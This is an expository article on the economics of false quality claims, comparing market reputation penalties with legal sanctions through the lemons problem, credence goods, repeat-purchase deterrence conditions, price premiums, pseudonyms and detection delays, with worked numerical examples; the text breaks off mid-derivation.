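# Loss of customers as a penalty for false claims: when market reputation can replace legal sanctions

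## False claims, lost customers and legal penalties: the basic ideas

A seller who passes off ordinary goods as high-quality goods risks two kinds of penalty. A court or regulator may impose a legal sanction, such as a fine, an award of damages or an order to stop. Buyers who learn of the false claim may buy less from the seller or pay less, and the resulting loss of profit is the market penalty. Economists and legal scholars study when the market penalty is large enough to keep sellers honest by itself, and what a legal sanction adds.

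In the online trade in Pokémon cards, for example, a card's price depends on its condition, which a buyer cannot verify from a listing. A seller can pay a certifier, a third party that inspects goods and vouches for them, or can describe the card as in top condition, which costs nothing. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026) collected 960,029 eBay listings of these cards for *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*. Sellers made their own claim about quality in 33% of the listings, used a certifier in 4% and made no claim in 63%.

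Suppose that a seller has a worn card that would fetch $30 without a description, but describes it as being in top condition and sells it for $100, gaining $70 by lying. If legislators have set a fine of $200 for misdescribing goods, the seller can look up that amount before listing the card and has to guess only the chance of having to pay it. Nobody can look up the market penalty. When the buyer sees the wear and leaves negative feedback, some later buyers choose another seller and others offer less. A dealer who sells hundreds of cards a month may lose thousands of dollars this way. Someone clearing out a childhood collection who tells the same lie and faces the same fine loses no future sales, because they have no more cards to sell.

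The market penalty for a false claim is endogenous, meaning that it results from the choices of buyers and sellers rather than being fixed in advance by an authority. It depends on the seller's profit margin and future sales, how many buyers hear of the lie, and what those buyers would otherwise have thought of the seller. The legal scholar Edward Iacobucci (2014) focuses on the last factor in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*. If every seller exaggerates, buyers think a known liar no worse than the average seller, so the loss is modest. The loss is larger if good sellers tell the truth and only bad ones lie, because the liar then forgoes the good reputation that an honest seller earns.

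The fine can move a market from one of these states to the other. In Iacobucci's two-type model, a moderate fine may make good sellers honest while bad ones keep lying, which increases the market penalty. A fine heavy enough to make everybody comply reduces that penalty again, because buyers can no longer use honesty to identify good sellers. Legislators who change the fine may therefore also change the market penalty, in a direction that is hard to predict.

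Either kind of penalty deters lying only if the chance of detection multiplied by the resulting loss is at least as large as the gain. If detection would cost the card seller $200 in future profit, lying for a $70 gain is profitable whenever the chance of detection is below 35%. At 30%, the expected loss is only $60. A fine of $50, payable whenever buyers find out, would raise the expected loss to $75 and make honesty the better choice. In practice, courts and buyers catch different lies, because a court needs proof and a disappointed buyer does not. Models of repeat purchase make the same comparison with a formula that adds up the profit the seller loses in all later periods.

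### The lemons problem

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a market in which the individual liar faces neither lost customers nor legal penalties. Owners of used cars know how good their cars are and buyers do not, so good cars and bad ones ("lemons" in American slang) sell at the same price.

In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. If buyers could see quality and had enough income, every car would be sold. When they cannot see it, a price of 1 attracts only the owners of cars with quality below 1. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, so buyers will pay at most 0.75. But at that price the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, the average falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay at most about 0.56. No cars are sold, because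 at any price the average quality on offer is half that price, and buyers will therefore pay only three-quarters of what sellers ask.

Akerlof put the cost of dishonesty in this example at half a unit per car, the difference between what the average car is worth to a buyer and to its owner. Since nobody buys a car, no buyer is cheated, and the whole cost comes from honest sales that don't take place.

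Buyers in the example react to bad quality by paying every seller less. A person who brings a bad car to market therefore lowers the price other sellers get and bears almost none of the loss. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, a founding paper on repeat purchase, make the same point about firms. If buyers cannot tell whose product they have bought, the whole industry loses sales. To deter false claims, a market penalty has to fall on the seller who lied, so buyers must know who that seller was.

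A brand name gives the consumer what Akerlof called "a means of retaliation", because a disappointed customer can buy less of that brand in future. Akerlof also mentioned restaurant chains, which in the United States in 1970 were mostly on highways between cities and served few local people. A traveller who will never pass the same restaurant again can still avoid the chain elsewhere, so one disappointing meal can lose the chain later sales.

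### Search, experience and credence goods

How soon buyers detect a false claim, if they ever do, depends on what they are buying. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality buyers can judge before they pay, from experience goods, whose quality they learn only through use. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use.

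A seller gains little by lying about a search good, because the buyer can check the claim before paying. A lie about an experience good can win one sale, but the buyer discovers it by using the product and can then go elsewhere. The market penalty is therefore most likely to work for experience goods. A buyer of a credence good may keep buying from a dishonest seller for years, and the seller loses nothing until someone better able to check the claim exposes it.

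Car repair is the usual example. A customer whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new engine the garage fitted or only a small adjustment. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the everyday advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part is evidence that the mechanic replaced something, but only a customer who can inspect it will know whether the replacement was necessary. The survey also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was one-third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This gap is consistent with surgeons recommending fewer needless operations to people who can judge the advice, though doctors' families may also differ from other patients in other ways.

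Dulleck and Kerschbamer reserve the term for cases like these, in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Other writers use it more widely. *Credence attributes*, a paper from the Australian state agency Consumer Affairs Victoria, applies it to claims that food is organic, free-range or free of antibiotics. Shoppers know that they want free-range eggs but cannot check the claim by eating one. The wider sense is more useful for false claims generally. A product can also fall into more than one class. A buyer sees the wear on a trading card as soon as the parcel arrives, but may own a skilful counterfeit for years without noticing.

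### What buyers can infer from a claim

In economics, a signal is an action from which others draw conclusions about something only the actor knows. A standard example is a long warranty, which costs the maker of a fragile product more than the maker of a sturdy one, so buyers can take it as evidence of sturdiness. Describing a trading card, however, is free for honest and dishonest sellers alike. Kido and Ohtsubo therefore look for the difference in what happens after the sale, when only the seller who lied loses reputation.

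The model has two types of card. In a dollar example, a good card is worth $100 to a buyer and a poor card is worth nothing. Thirty cards in every hundred are good, so before hearing any claim, buyers put the chance of a good card at 0.3. This starting belief is called the prior, written π₀. Buyers pay what they expect a card to be worth, so a card without a description sells for $30. The outcome depends on how much future profit an owner loses by describing a poor card as good.

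| Future profit lost by lying | Poor cards that owners describe as good | Price of a card described as good | Type of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | none | $100 | separating |
| $40 | about 18% | $70 | semi-separating |
| $0 | all | $30 | pooling |

In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. With a loss of $80, an owner who lies ends up with $20, less than the $30 they would get by saying nothing. Only owners of good cards therefore make the claim, and buyers can believe it completely. This is called a separating equilibrium. With no loss, every owner makes the claim, so buyers learn nothing from it and pay the same $30 as before. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium.

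A loss of $40 leads to an outcome in between. If buyers believed every claim, lying would bring in $60 after the loss, and all owners of poor cards would lie. But if they all lied, the price would drop to $30 and each would lose $10. The market settles when about 13 of the 70 poor cards carry the claim alongside the 30 good ones. Roughly 70% of claims are then true, buyers pay $70, and a liar keeps $30 after the loss, the same as from staying silent. In this semi-separating equilibrium, buyers are right to give the claim some weight but not to trust it fully.

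These figures rely on Kido and Ohtsubo's simplification of taking the price of a card without a description as given. In the separating case, only poor cards go without a description, so buyers who reasoned more strictly would notice this and pay nothing for them. An owner would then gain $100 by lying instead of $70, and a loss of $80 would no longer be enough to deter lying. The size of the market penalty needed therefore depends partly on what buyers infer about a seller who gives no description.

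### Why buyers leave

Buyers may stop buying from a seller caught making false claims because they now expect worse goods, or because they want to punish the seller for lying. Iacobucci argues that this distinction is crucial and that scholars have not always drawn it clearly.

The two motives lead to different choices when a seller caught lying offers goods that buyers can check before purchase, at $5 less than anyone else charges. Buyers who have only revised their expectations will accept the offer, because they don't have to rely on the seller's word. Buyers in Klein and Leffler's model behave this way, refusing to buy from a known cheat only when they cannot determine a product's quality before purchase. Buyers who want to punish the seller will pay the extra $5 to buy elsewhere.

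Deliberate punishment is weak because the buyer who punishes bears the whole $5 cost, while the benefit of helping to deter future lies goes to all buyers, most of them strangers. Each buyer would prefer that somebody else did it. Buyers who leave because they have revised their expectations make no such sacrifice. A buyer who thinks that a seller's next card will also be worn is better off with another seller, whatever other buyers do. Klein and Leffler's buyers choose among many similar firms, so they lose nothing by dropping one. For this reason, Iacobucci considers self-interested departure the more plausible penalty in commercial markets with many participants.

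Some evidence supports this view. Several of the studies that Iacobucci reviews found large losses beyond the legal penalty only when a firm had wronged the people it dealt with, rather than third parties or the public. Customers of a firm that misleads its customers have reason to expect the same treatment, but they have less reason to worry about their own purchases if the firm has laundered money. If many customers wanted to punish wrongdoing, both firms would presumably suffer.

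### What "substitute for law" means

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "the bonds of words are too weak" to hold people to their promises without some coercive power. Klein and Leffler examine when the prospect of repeat sales can hold firms to their promises instead. They assume that no government or other third party enforces contracts, so a firm that supplies worse goods than it promised pays no fine or damages. They also assume that managers seek only wealth and place no value on honesty for its own sake.

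Under this assumption, the government in Klein and Leffler's model still enforces property rights, to the extent that consumers choose freely whom to deal with and must pay for what they receive. The model rules out theft by either side but allows fraud, so firms can supply goods of lower quality than they promised and consumers can pay with cheques that bounce. When economists ask whether the market penalty can substitute for law, they usually mean this narrower replacement, in which the state does nothing about the lie but still protects the buyer's freedom to walk away.

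The assumption is most realistic where courts are of little use. Klein and Leffler give the example of a hamburger's taste, which a restaurant can promise but a judge can hardly measure. Even where a judge could measure quality, litigation may cost more than the purchase was worth. Klein and Leffler also cite evidence, which they call sketchy, from the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay. He found in 1963 that firms very seldom relied on formal contracts or the threat of legal sanctions in dealing with one another, and that they kept each other to their promises mainly through the prospect of future business.

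They also concede that property law and the private enforcement of promises are very difficult to separate in practice. In their model, buyers must know which firm made which product, and a firm that buyers have abandoned cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. In most real markets, buyers can rely on a name partly because the law stops other firms from copying it.

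## Repeat purchase: how much future profit keeps a seller honest

A seller who lies about quality profits immediately, but the market penalty is spread over the later periods in which the seller earns less than before. To decide whether lying is profitable, the seller has to work out what those future losses are worth today.

### The deterrence condition

A firm sells shirts and promises that the colour will last. A colourfast shirt costs $20 to make and a shirt with cheap dye costs $10. Buyers cannot tell which they have until they wash it. The firm gains an extra $10 by selling the cheap shirt at the price of the good one. This extra profit from lying is G, and the profit per period from honesty is h. After exposure, when buyers in general learn that the claim was false, the firm earns only b per period, which may be zero, or positive if people will still pay something for a shirt that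 fades.

A dollar next period is worth less than a dollar now, because money invested now earns interest. The weight on next period's profit is δ, which equals 1/(1+r) at an interest rate of r per period. An honest firm that expects to trade forever is therefore worth

h + δh + δ²h + … = h/(1−δ).

A lying firm earns h + G in the current period. Buyers then detect the lie with chance d, and from the next period on the firm earns b, a stream worth b/(1−δ) when it begins. With chance 1−d they notice nothing, and the firm is back where it started, free to lie again. If L is the value of lying until exposure, then

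L = h + G + δ[d·b/(1−δ) + (1−d)·L].

Lying and honesty are equally good when L equals h/(1−δ). Putting h/(1−δ) in place of L on both sides and cancelling leaves G = [δd/(1−δ)](h−b). If the gain is any larger than this, lying pays. The deterrence condition is therefore

G ≤ [δd/(1−δ)](h−b).

An exposed firm loses h−b in each later period. Dividing by 1−δ adds up the discounted losses, multiplying by δ accounts for their starting one period after the lie, and d is the chance that the lie is exposed. The same condition applies to a firm that plans to lie only once, because a liar who isn't caught faces the same choice in the next period.

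With certain detection (d = 1), δ = 0.9 and a gain G of $10, the multiplier δd/(1−δ) is 9. An honest firm must then earn at least $10/9, or about $1.11, more per period than it would after exposure. This difference has to match the interest on the gain, because a δ of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate r of 11.1%, and a liar could invest the $10 and collect $1.11 in every later period. When detection is certain, the condition is therefore h−b ≥ rG for any δ. If buyers detected only half of all lies each period, the required difference would double.

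A period in this formula is the time between purchases, so the interest rate per period depends on how often people buy. The table assumes that interest is 5% a year and that buyers always detect a lie before their next purchase.

| Time between purchases | Interest over that time | Smallest h−b that deters a $10 lie |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.4% | $0.04 |
| One year | 5% | $0.50 |
| Five years | 27.6% | $2.76 |
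| Ten years | 62.9% | $6.29 |

The threat of losing customers deters a coffee seller much more than a roofer, because people buy coffee more often. Klein and Leffler add that a franchise chain can shorten the interval between purchases, because customers treat what happens at one outlet as information about the others.

### Why cheating pays at the competitive price

Klein and Leffler set up their model to make the market penalty as effective as possible. Consumers tell each other about quality at no cost, so when a firm cheats one customer, all of them know by the next period, and they never forget. From then on, nobody pays the firm for any quality they cannot check before purchase. This means that d = 1, and that b = 0 because competition holds the price of the lowest quality down to its cost.

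Even so, cheating is always profitable at the perfectly competitive price. Competition pushes the price of a colourfast shirt down to its cost of $20, so an honest firm earns nothing above its costs and h is zero. A firm caught lying therefore loses no future profit, and any gain from the lie leaves it better off. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay more than $10 for any shirt. No firm makes colourfast shirts, and buyers who would gladly have paid $20 for one go without. As in Akerlof's used-car market, the harm is that honest sales don't take place.

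High-quality goods therefore have to sell for more than they cost to produce. The price premium is the part of the price above the lowest average cost of producing the promised quality. In the shirt example, a premium of $1.11, for a price of $21.11, is just enough to make honesty as profitable as lying.

Klein and Leffler express the condition as a ratio. An honest firm receives h at the end of every period, a stream worth h/r today. A cheat receives h + G once, at the end of the first period, which is worth (h+G)/(1+r) today. Honesty is at least as good if

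(h+G)/h ≤ (1+r)/r.

Subtracting 1 from each side gives G/h ≤ 1/r, which is the deterrence condition with d = 1 and b = 0. At an interest rate of 5%, (1+r)/r is 21, so a firm stays honest unless cheating would bring in more than 21 times its normal profit for the period.

In the shirt example, G stays at $10 whatever the price, because the firm sells the same number of shirts whether or not it cheats. In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm can produce more when it cheats, since low quality is cheaper to make. Raising the price then increases the reward for cheating as well as the reward for honesty, and it is not obvious that any price is high enough to keep the firm honest.

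Their example, which uses a 5% interest rate, shows why some price is usually high enough to keep a seller honest. Suppose an honest firm sells 100 shirts a year. Adding a dollar to the price brings it $100 every year, which is worth $2,000 today. The same dollar brings a cheat who sells 2,100 shirts a single payment of $2,100 a year from now, also worth $2,000 today. As long as the cheat sells fewer than 2,100 shirts, which is 21 times the honest firm's output, each dollar added to the price favours honesty, and a high enough price will make honesty the better choice.

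Few manufacturers could expand that much in one period, but Klein and Leffler give money as one exception. Printing another note costs almost nothing, so a private issuer could issue a huge quantity before anyone reacted, and no realistic premium would outweigh the gain. They suggest this is one reason governments supply money.

### How a premium survives free entry

A shirt that costs $20 to make and sells for $21.11 should attract new firms, which normally compete until the profit is gone. In Klein and Leffler's model, they cannot do this by cutting the price. Rational buyers know that a firm charging less than $21.11 would earn more by cheating, so they take a lower price as a sign of cheap dye. This keeps the price from falling below $21.11, although no authority has set a minimum.

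Firms compete instead by spending on their brand. They buy assets that are useful only to that brand and become worthless if the firm's false claims are exposed, such as a logo or an expensive sign with the firm's name on it. They keep spending until the investment equals the present value of the premium. At 11.1% interest, a premium of $1.11 per period is worth $10 today, so a firm can spend up to $10 for each shirt it expects to sell per period. The premium is then only a normal return on that investment, so new firms have no reason to enter.

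The $10 also equals the gain from one lie. Klein and Leffler compare the investment to collateral that the firm loses if it cheats. Competition pushes firms towards the collateral that customers value most. This may explain why expensive shops lay carpets cut to fit the premises. Such carpets have little resale value, but customers get some pleasure from them.

Assets used in production can serve the same purpose if the owner would lose money by selling them. A firm that buys a machine that is hard to resell has more to lose than one that rents by the month, so it needs a smaller premium. For this reason, some franchisers own or lease the land and rent it to the franchisee, who pays for the fixtures. A franchisee who cheats customers can then lose the site and everything installed there.

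Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, accept that a high enough price keeps firms honest but dispute the account of brand spending. If buyers already know every firm's costs, they can tell from the price alone whether honesty pays. They learn nothing more from an expensive sign, so a firm that does without one keeps the money. In their version of the model, some firms keep earning a profit despite free entry. Newcomers can't sell at any price because buyers trust only the established firms. The model doesn't explain how those firms came to be trusted.

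*Reputation and Product Quality* (Allen, 1984) shows that a firm with fixed costs can charge a premium over the cost of making one more unit and still only break even. The firm has a reason to cut its price and sell more, but it doesn't, because buyers would realise that low quality had become the more profitable choice.

### Reputation as an investment

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explains what the price premium pays for without relying on sellers' spending on signs or carpets. Buyers do not trust a new firm, so it has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until buyers have tried them. The premium repays established sellers for this cost of building a reputation and also stops them from cutting quality.

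In Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), the working-paper version, two requirements together determine the price. Let c be the cost of the promised quality and c₀ the cost of the lowest quality on the market. An established firm must not gain by cutting quality for one period and leaving, which requires a price of at least c + r(c−c₀). A newcomer must not be able to make a profit over its lifetime, which requires a price of at most c + r(c−c₀). The only price that satisfies both is

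p = c + r(c−c₀).

For the shirts this is $20 + 0.111 × $10, or $21.11 again. A newcomer sells its first colourfast shirt for $10 and loses $10 on it. It then earns $1.11 in each later period, a stream worth exactly $10. Anyone who looks only at the later accounts will see unusually high profits. Shapiro warns that researchers studying consumer-goods industries can mistake these profits for evidence of market power if they leave reputation out of the firm's assets.

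The formula also implies that the premium increases with quality, because a dishonest seller saves more by supplying the lowest quality in place of a better product. If the lowest-quality shirt costs $10 to make, the premium must be $1.11 for a shirt that costs $20 to make and $5.56 for one that costs $60.

A minimum quality standard reduces how much a seller can save by cheating. Suppose the law bans shirts that cost less than $15 to make, and firms obey. A seller whose shirts should cost $20 to make can then save at most $5 per shirt by cheating, so the premium halves to $0.56. Shapiro notes that established firms suffer a capital loss when this happens, since their reputations now earn less.

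Buyers of good shirts gain from the lower price. Some people who used to buy the cheapest shirt gain too, because they would have bought a better one at cost but were unwilling to pay the premium on top. People who wanted the $10 shirt lose, because they can no longer buy it. Shapiro finds that the best standard always leaves some buyers in this position. If the standard is so low that it excludes nothing anyone wants, raising it slightly barely harms the least demanding buyers, while everyone who buys better quality pays a smaller premium.

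The standard helps buyers by lowering the cost of keeping sellers honest. This argument for regulation does not depend on protecting gullible consumers, because buyers in the model are never deceived, with or without a standard.

### Why refusing to buy is credible

A threat deters only if the person who makes it would carry it out. When a firm that has sold fading shirts promises to do better, buyers may be tempted to give it another chance. If the firm expects this, it has little reason to fear losing customers.

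In the equilibrium that Rasmusen and Perri describe, buyers have no such temptation. They expect a firm that has cheated to go on cheating. The firm expects to earn no future premium, so it has nothing to lose by cheating and would supply low quality to anyone who bought from it. Each side's expectation makes the other's correct. Buyers lose nothing by avoiding the firm, because another firm offers a good shirt at the same price. The firm can't win them back by cutting its price, because a lower price would make honesty even less profitable.

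The same reasoning supports a much worse outcome, which Rasmusen and Perri call the Pessimistic Equilibrium. Buyers trust no firm. A new firm that promised good quality at $21.11 would find no customers, and since it would expect none, it would have no reason to keep the promise. No firm enters, so buyers never learn that a firm would have been honest if they had trusted it and it had expected them to.

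Both outcomes are possible with the same costs and interest rate. When the deterrence condition holds, honesty can last once buyers expect it, but the condition does not ensure that they will expect it.

Competition for customers may also destroy the premium. A firm could offer an introductory price of $15 and announce that the price will later return to $21.11. If buyers accept that the later premium will keep the firm honest, the discount no longer makes them suspicious, and other firms have to match it or lose their customers. *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (Kranton, 2003) finds that when firms compete for market share like this, equilibria with high quality may not exist. In the earlier models, the premium survives partly because buyers choose at random among trusted firms, so no firm can win customers from another.

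Some evidence from Airbnb, the home-rental platform, is consistent with this concern. The economist Michelangelo Rossi used a 2017 change in San Francisco's rules to estimate how competition affects hosts. When the number of competitors around a listing rose by 10%, guests' ratings of the host's effort fell by more than one standard deviation. Rossi argues that competition reduces hosts' profits and so leaves them with less to protect.

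### When buyers do not know the seller's costs

Buyers can judge whether a premium is large enough only if they know what the product costs to make. A price of $21.11 gives an efficient firm a reason to be honest, but a less efficient firm might charge the same price while intending to cheat.

Klein and Leffler argue that conspicuous spending helps buyers in this case. A firm that has spent heavily on advertising can recover the money only through years of sales at a premium, so the advertising is evidence that a premium exists. Its content hardly matters as long as viewers can see that it was expensive, so the celebrity in a commercial need not use the product. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm can fake the expense too, by buying a local slot on a national television programme and then boasting that it appeared there.

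Rasmusen and Perri work out when conspicuous spending is convincing. Suppose efficient firms can make a colourfast shirt for $20, inefficient firms need $25, and both can make a fading shirt for $10. At a price of $21.11, an inefficient firm would lose money on every colourfast shirt, but it could sell one fading shirt, earn $11.11 and disappear. To show that it is not such a firm, an efficient firm spends $11.11 on something conspicuous in its first period. An impostor that spent as much would make no profit on its single sale. The efficient firm recovers the money from the $1.11 premium it earns in that period and every later one, and in this case it too makes no profit over its lifetime.

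If it costs inefficient firms $12 to make even a shirt that fades, an impostor can earn only $9.11. The efficient firm then needs to spend only $9.11 on its brand, and it keeps the remaining $2. Brand spending therefore absorbs the entire premium only when both types of firm can make bad products at the same cost.

Without a signal of this kind, buyers could insist on a price that keeps even inefficient firms honest, which here is $26.67. Rasmusen and Perri note that the market might then consist entirely of inefficient firms. An efficient firm that offered the same shirt for less would look like a cheat.

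### New names

Klein and Leffler assume that a cheating seller cannot return under a new name. If it could, and buyers trusted each new name at once, it could keep changing names, sell fading shirts for $21.11 in every period, and lose nothing when exposed.

Distrust of newcomers removes this opportunity. In Shapiro's model, a cheat who starts again must sell another good shirt for $10, like any other new firm, and so gains nothing by starting again. Shapiro states that without this assumption there would be no equilibrium, because firms could enter, cheat for one period and leave.

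Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study the same problem on the internet, where creating a new identity may take only a few keystrokes. In their model, traders meet in random pairs. Each earns 1 point if both behave well, but a trader who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2 and the partner loses 1. Newcomers have to put up with bad treatment from established traders. Traders who cheat and take a new name therefore gain 1 extra point, but then get −1 instead of 1 when they meet an established trader.

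This arrangement penalizes honest newcomers, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick prove that as long as names are free, no other arrangement produces substantially more cooperation in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. An entry fee would allow others to trust newcomers, but would keep out people who expect to gain little from trading. Friedman and Resnick therefore propose an identifier that hides a person's real name and that each person can obtain only once.

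Some firms change their names to escape a bad record. McDevitt (2011), in *Names and Reputations*, finds that a residential plumbing firm with complaints one standard deviation above average is 133.2% more likely to change its name. Firms with long track records are less likely to change theirs.

*Banking on a Corporate Rebrand* (Mitchener, Jaremski and Rieder, 2026) examines whether a new name wins customers back. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the few banks that kept German names lost deposits and market share relative to other banks. Banks that switched to a neutral name avoided 75% to 85% of the damage, and those that chose a patriotic one avoided all of it. However, these banks had cheated nobody. Customers objected only to the name, so changing it might have helped less if a bank had defrauded its depositors.

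### Final periods

If everyone knows when a firm will close, no premium can keep it honest. In the last period the firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and buyers pay only for the lowest quality. In the period before that, the firm has no premium to look forward to, so it cheats then too. The same argument applies to every earlier period, so the firm never sells high quality, however distant the closing date.

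Klein and Leffler point out that this reasoning requires buyers to know a date after which the firm will not exist. If they know only that it will close some day, honest dealing is still possible, although buyers will sometimes deal with a firm in its final period and be cheated. Suppose the shirt firm has a 90% chance of surviving each period, and neither it nor its buyers know more than that. Its weight on next period's profit falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the profit needed to deter a $10 lie rises from $1.11 to $2.35. A smaller premium will keep a firm honest if it expects to grow.

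*Rating Systems and the End-Game Effect* (Belletti, Pronkina and Rossi, 2024) examines Airbnb hosts in Los Angeles who knew in advance that new rules would force them off the platform. It compares guests' ratings of check-in, communication and cleanliness, which depend on a host's effort, with ratings of location, which do not. Effort fell in the last periods before the hosts left, and the decline was statistically significant. However, these hosts were providing a worse service, which is not quite the same as making a false claim.

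### One reputation for several products

Virgin began as a record label and later put its name on an airline, vodka and soft drinks. If customers who catch such a company lying about one product stop trusting all its products, the company has more to lose from each lie. Klein and Leffler conclude that a diversified firm needs a smaller premium on each product.

In *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, Rasmusen (2012) finds that selling several products under one brand helps keep a firm honest only if the firm has a monopoly in at least one of them. A competitive firm earns just enough on each product to keep it honest about that product. If it sells two and lies about both at once, it doubles both the gain and the loss, so it needs the same premium on each product as it would if it sold only one.

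A monopolist can charge more than the minimum needed to keep it honest. Suppose that one product earns it $5 more per period than it would if the monopolist were caught lying, although a loss of $1.11 per period would be enough to deter a $10 lie. The monopolist wants to add a second product with the same sales and the same temptation to lie, but buyers will pay a premium of only $0.50 for it. A separate firm selling that product would cheat. The monopolist would gain $20 by lying about both products but lose $5.50 in every later period, which is more than the $2.22 needed to deter it. Profit from the established product therefore guarantees the quality of the new one, and the monopolist keeps all of that profit.

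Rasmusen and Klein and Leffler disagree partly because they make different assumptions about timing. Klein and Leffler reason that customers of a diversified firm buy from it more often and so can react sooner, whereas the firm in Rasmusen's model sells both products in every period. Both arguments depend on customers treating one lie as evidence about everything the firm sells, and Rasmusen acknowledges that standard game theory gives them no particular reason to do so.

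Monopoly can also weaken the penalty, because customers of an exposed monopolist cannot switch to another seller. If they would pay $13 for a fading shirt that costs the monopolist $10, it still earns $3 per shirt after exposure. To deter cheating, the profit from honest selling must then be at least $4.11 per shirt, so the minimum price rises from $21.11 to $24.11.

### Who pays for the deterrence

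A liar pays a court's fine, but in the repeat-purchase models buyers fund the deterrent by paying a premium on every purchase, even though no firm lies or suffers the penalty. Klein and Leffler liken this premium to "protection money". Buyers get some of it back if the firm spends it on things they enjoy, such as pleasant shops, or if they buy from new firms that are selling below cost.

The premium also prevents some worthwhile sales. A colourfast shirt costs $10 more to make than a fading one, but sells for $11.11 more. A buyer who values lasting colour at an extra $10.50 would gain from buying the better shirt at cost, but at these prices will choose the fading one. If all buyers are like this, no firm sells colourfast shirts, even though a price of $21.11 would meet the deterrence condition. Other buyers leave the market. In a version of the model in which firms choose how much to produce,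 Shapiro finds that production is also inefficient, because there are too few high-quality firms and each makes more than it can produce efficiently.

Relying on repeat purchase is not always the cheapest way to secure quality. Klein and Leffler expect contracts with legal penalties to cost less when quality is easy to specify and easy for an outsider to measure. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, a survey of both kinds of enforcement, also concludes that repeat purchase is not generally the most efficient arrangement. Tying payment to how the product performs, or improving the law, can often increase total output.

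The parties can also combine a contract with reputation. MacLeod gives the example of fresh fruit that spoils because the delivery truck's cooling fails. If the seller has simply promised good fruit, its reputation may suffer through no fault of its own. But if the contract sets a lower price for spoiled fruit, the seller's reputation suffers only if it refuses to reduce the price.

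## Late, missed and mistaken detection

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers discover every lie within one period and never blame an honest firm. Real buyers may find out years later or not at all, and they sometimes abandon a seller who told the truth. Each of these problems increases the profit that a seller must stand to lose for honesty to be more profitable than lying.

### Missed lies and slow discovery

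In the shirt example, where δ is 0.9, the deterrence condition requires h−b to be at least $1.11/d. If buyers have a 50% chance of detecting the lie each period, the firm must earn $2.22 more per shirt by staying honest than it would after exposure. If the chance is 5%, it must earn $22.22 more. A shirt that costs $20 to make would have to sell for $42.22 at that 5% chance if an exposed firm earns nothing.

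Detection may also be certain but late. Suppose that the cheap dye looks perfect for exactly T periods, after which everybody learns the truth. A lying firm earns h+G in each of those periods and b in every later one. Lying is no better than honesty if

(h+G)(1−δ^T)/(1−δ) + δ^T·b/(1−δ) ≤ h/(1−δ).

Multiplying by 1−δ and rearranging gives

G(1−δ^T) ≤ δ^T(h−b).

With T = 5, δ^T is about 0.59, so h−b must be at least $6.94. The table compares a fixed delay with detection that could happen in any period but takes the same time on average.

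| Average periods until exposure | Chance per period, if timing is random | Smallest h−b, random timing | Smallest h−b, fixed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $1.11 | $1.11 |
| 2 | 50% | $2.22 | $2.35 |
| 5 | 20% | $5.56 | $6.94 |
| 10 | 10% | $11.11 | $18.68 |
| 20 | 5% | $22.22 | $72.25 |

A seller whose lies cannot be detected for 20 periods collects the gain from lying 20 times before losing any profit, and by then the lost profit is worth little in today's money. If a seller might be caught at any time, it could lose all future profit after the first period. Products whose defects all appear at a known age therefore need a much larger penalty than products that fail unpredictably.

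The deterrence condition allows only two choices, honesty or one particular lie. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality and Seller Reputation* (working paper 1980, journal article 1982), Shapiro models a monopolist who can choose any level of quality. The seller's reputation is the quality that buyers expect, and it moves gradually towards the quality they receive. If buyers take longer to learn how good a new product is, the seller chooses a lower quality. A seller who can change quality over time may settle at a constant level, but that level is always lower than it would be if buyers could see quality before paying.

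Shapiro's example is a lawyer who takes one case per period and decides how hard to work on it. Suppose each hour of work adds $100 to the fee once it shows in the lawyer's reputation. The first hour costs $10 in effort, the second $20, and so on. If clients could observe the work, the lawyer would put in 10 hours. If reputation depends only on the previous case, an hour's work today is worth $90, because the higher fee comes a period later, and the lawyer works 9 hours. If clients give 90% of the weight to the old reputation and 10% to the latest case, the lawyer works only about 4.7 hours.

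These clients soon learn to expect 4.7 hours of work and pay accordingly. But they miss out on further hours that would have benefited them more than the effort burdened the lawyer.

A seller can also influence how fast buyers learn. In another version of Shapiro's model, buyers learn faster as more people buy, and a monopolist with an undeservedly good reputation sells less than it otherwise would to keep that reputation longer. Some sellers may never settle at one quality. If a seller earns more by running down its reputation than it spends on rebuilding it, its best plan is to alternate between the two.

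### Honest sellers who lose customers by mistake

Buyers who try a product may still misjudge it. Shapiro points out that a client who loses a case cannot easily tell whether the lawyer was bad or the case was weak. In each period, let e be the chance that buyers conclude that an honest seller has lied, and let d be the chance that they conclude that a lying seller has lied.

An honest firm can now lose its customers too. Let X be the difference in value between a firm that buyers trust and one they have abandoned. An honest firm earns h−b more this period and keeps its advantage with chance 1−e, so

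X = (h−b) + δ(1−e)X, which gives X = (h−b)/(1−δ+δe).

Lying for one period brings in G and raises the chance of losing X from e to d. Honesty therefore pays if

G ≤ δ(d−e)(h−b)/(1−δ+δe).

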